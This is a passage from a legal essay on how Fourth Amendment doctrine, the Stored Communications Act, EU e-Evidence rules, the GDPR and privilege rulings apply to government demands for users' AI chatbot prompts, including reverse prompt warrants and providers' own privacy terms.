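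The Supreme Court has been narrowing the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply the doctrine to a week of phone location records. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, it held that police also conduct a search when they get two hours of location history from Google. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared this history to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. She added that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

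*Chatrie* doesn't mention chatbots, and a prompt isn't location data. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) argues that *Warshak* covers prompts, since a prompt is a message that someone wrote and entrusted to a company. That seems right, and a prompt often reveals more than an email. But the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question, and Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* points out that Kagan's comparison with emails was not part of the binding decision. The panel described by Perkins Coie also warned that a court might reach a different conclusion about an agent that passes data to many other companies' tools.

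So far, the government has usually sought warrants anyway. The Maine warrant was the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's chats. According to Pfefferkorn, the FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's assistant. In June 2026, a securities-fraud defendant named Kim tried to stop another warrant to OpenAI, arguing that it would expose his discussions with his lawyer. Inner City Press (2026) reported that the judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had decided. She then refused to quash the warrant but let Kim claim privilege over particular items later.

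All these demands concerned a known suspect. Suppose instead that the Chicago police find two men outside the dissident's home and ask OpenAI to identify everyone who has typed her name. The results might include the German user, but also her friends, journalists and people who had only read about her. Stanford CIS (2025) calls this kind of demand a "reverse prompt warrant".

State courts disagree about whether privacy protections apply when police ask a search engine to find everyone who searched for a given term. Colorado's supreme court recognised a privacy interest in search history in 2023, while Pennsylvania's ruled in 2025 that police needed no warrant for such a search. Google's experience with location warrants suggests that demands covering many users can multiply quickly. It received 982 warrants for data on phones near a crime scene in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2025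 it moved location history onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants for that data. An AI provider that can't search all its users' chats by keyword could similarly say that it is unable to comply, but it would also lose a good way to find operators.

The Fourth Amendment may not protect the German user. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that it didn't cover a search in Mexico of property belonging to a foreigner with no significant voluntary ties to the United States. A German in Berlin therefore probably couldn't object to the search of their prompts, though an American living there could. The Stored Communications Act does protect foreigners' emails on American servers, a federal appeals court held in 2011. But Pervaiz (2026) notes that the Act's categories also help determine who falls under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That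 section lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which took effect on August 18, 2026, gave German prosecutors a faster way to get a suspect's data. They can now send an order directly to a provider's representative in another EU country, who normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. If the order covers content such as conversations, a judge must approve it and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, as stalking does in Germany.

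Two things could still block the order. The regulation covers services that store data for users only if storage is a "defining component" of the service, and a provider could argue that it isn't one for a chatbot. The Stored Communications Act may also forbid the American parent company from giving the contents of communications to a foreign government that has no special agreement with the United States.

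The laws also conflict in the other direction. Under the GDPR, an American warrant isn't by itself a valid reason to send a European's data to American police. An American company will usually obey the warrant anyway, because the court that issued it can punish the company for refusing.

### When a provider's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a provider can search its own servers without a warrant and report what it finds. The police may then look at whatever the company has already examined. The Supreme Court established this private search rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), after delivery company employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents.

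The rule is harder to apply when only software has checked a file. Google reported images that its software had matched to known child abuse material, though no employee had opened the files. A federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) that the police needed a warrant to open them. Two other appeals courts had already allowed police to open such files without a warrant, partly because a match with a known image is almost certain to be correct.

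A classifier's score for a chat is much less certain, so the case for requiring a warrant is stronger. A provider should therefore have a person read a flagged chat before sending it to the police. This also protects users, because the reviewer may notice that the chat is harmless. The reviewer should send only the messages they have read, since the police may need a warrant for the rest.

A company can also lose its private status by acting as the government's agent. Courts have no simple test for this, but they ask how much the government encouraged or directed the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo had investigated accounts involved in the sexual abuse of children in the Philippines and discussed its findings with the FBI. An appeals court held that Yahoo was not the government's agent, because it had its own interest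 in removing those users from its service.

By that standard, the provider in the example isn't a government agent, because it wrote the classifier to enforce its own rules and nobody in government had asked about the user. It could become one if the FBI gave it a list of dissidents' enemies and asked it to read their chats every week. A single tip from the police probably wouldn't make the provider an agent if it would investigate the same tip from anyone else.

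If officials regularly choose which users an AI company investigates, a court could throw out the evidence against anyone the Fourth Amendment protects. This is a good reason for AI companies to keep some distance from intelligence agencies. A provider should also record why it started each investigation, before anyone has a reason to revise the explanation.

A law that required providers to scan every chat would raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Congress avoided this with child abuse material by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Any future duty to report threats of violence should follow that model.

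### Using the prompt in court

The German user's plan might not be a crime yet. American and German stalking laws both generally require repeated acts. Under American law, though, an agreement with the two men could be a conspiracy once somebody took a step to carry it out. The prompt would mainly help prove intent. German prosecutors might have to bring the case, because Germany doesn't extradite its own citizens to the United States.

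Users who ask a chatbot for legal advice after the police start investigating them get little protection either. In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million had used Claude to outline possible defences without being told to by his lawyers. Judge Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, covered the about 31 documents recording these conversations.

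Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data. He also found, though he called this a closer question, that the defendant hadn't used Claude to obtain legal advice. The test was whether the defendant wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims providing it, not whether he later shared its answers with his lawyers. Rakoff suggested the result might have been different if the lawyers had told him to use Claude.

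In *Heppner*, the FBI had seized the documents at the defendant's home with a warrant, so Rakoff did not decide whether the government could get them from Anthropic or whether the Fourth Amendment protects prompts. His finding that the defendant could not expect confidentiality predates *Chatrie*. The two decisions are compatible, because someone can share information too widely for legal privilege and still have a right to keep the police from searching it.

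New York state judge Rhonda Fischer reached a different result in a civil case. She blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and work product, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records, Ruling AI Logs Are Protected* (2026). Her ruling doesn't bind federal judges, but it shows that privilege for chats is still in dispute.

Prosecutors often don't need the provider, because they can find the evidence on the user's device. Clough (2026), in *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*, reports that a judge refused to exclude evidence that included AI-generated pictures of a burning city on an arson suspect's phone. In Midpage's *United States v. Bauer*, FBI agents seized a running computer and photographed the ChatGPT queries on it. If the German police seized the user's laptop, they could find the chat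 without asking anyone in California or Ireland.

### Where a provider's terms are stricter than the law

A provider can promise users more privacy than the law requires. OpenAI's policy is to give American police the contents of chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, even though the text of the Stored Communications Act sometimes requires less. The policy also requires requests to identify the account clearly, which would rule out a reverse prompt warrant. OpenAI could fight such a warrant in court, but its policy would not override a valid order. xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions subpoenas as well as warrants.

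Anthropic's access rules also let its staff read far fewer stored conversations than American law would allow, and a zero data retention contract forbids storage that the law would allow.

Breaking such promises can itself be illegal. A business customer could sue for breach of contract, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2004 it brought a case against a company that had changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected. A provider that wants more freedom to share suspicious chats should therefore change its terms openly and apply the change only to new chats.

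### People whose prompts came through a relay

The customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek whose prompts reached Claude had no such promises from Anthropic. The Stored Communications Act may not help them much either. Anthropic's account holders were the relays, and Anthropic could argue that it was the recipient of messages the relays chose to send. A customer could answer that the Act also mentions the "originator" of a message, who here is the person who wrote it. No court seems to have decided between these views. Chinese customers in China probably couldn't rely on the Fourth Amendment.

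Europeans whose conversations Xiaomi replayed to Claude have a better claim, though mostly against Xiaomi. The GDPR applies to a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Anthropic didn't offer these people a service, but studying what particular users were doing could count as monitoring. If it does, Anthropic would need a legal basis for keeping their prompts and would normally have to notify those it could identify.
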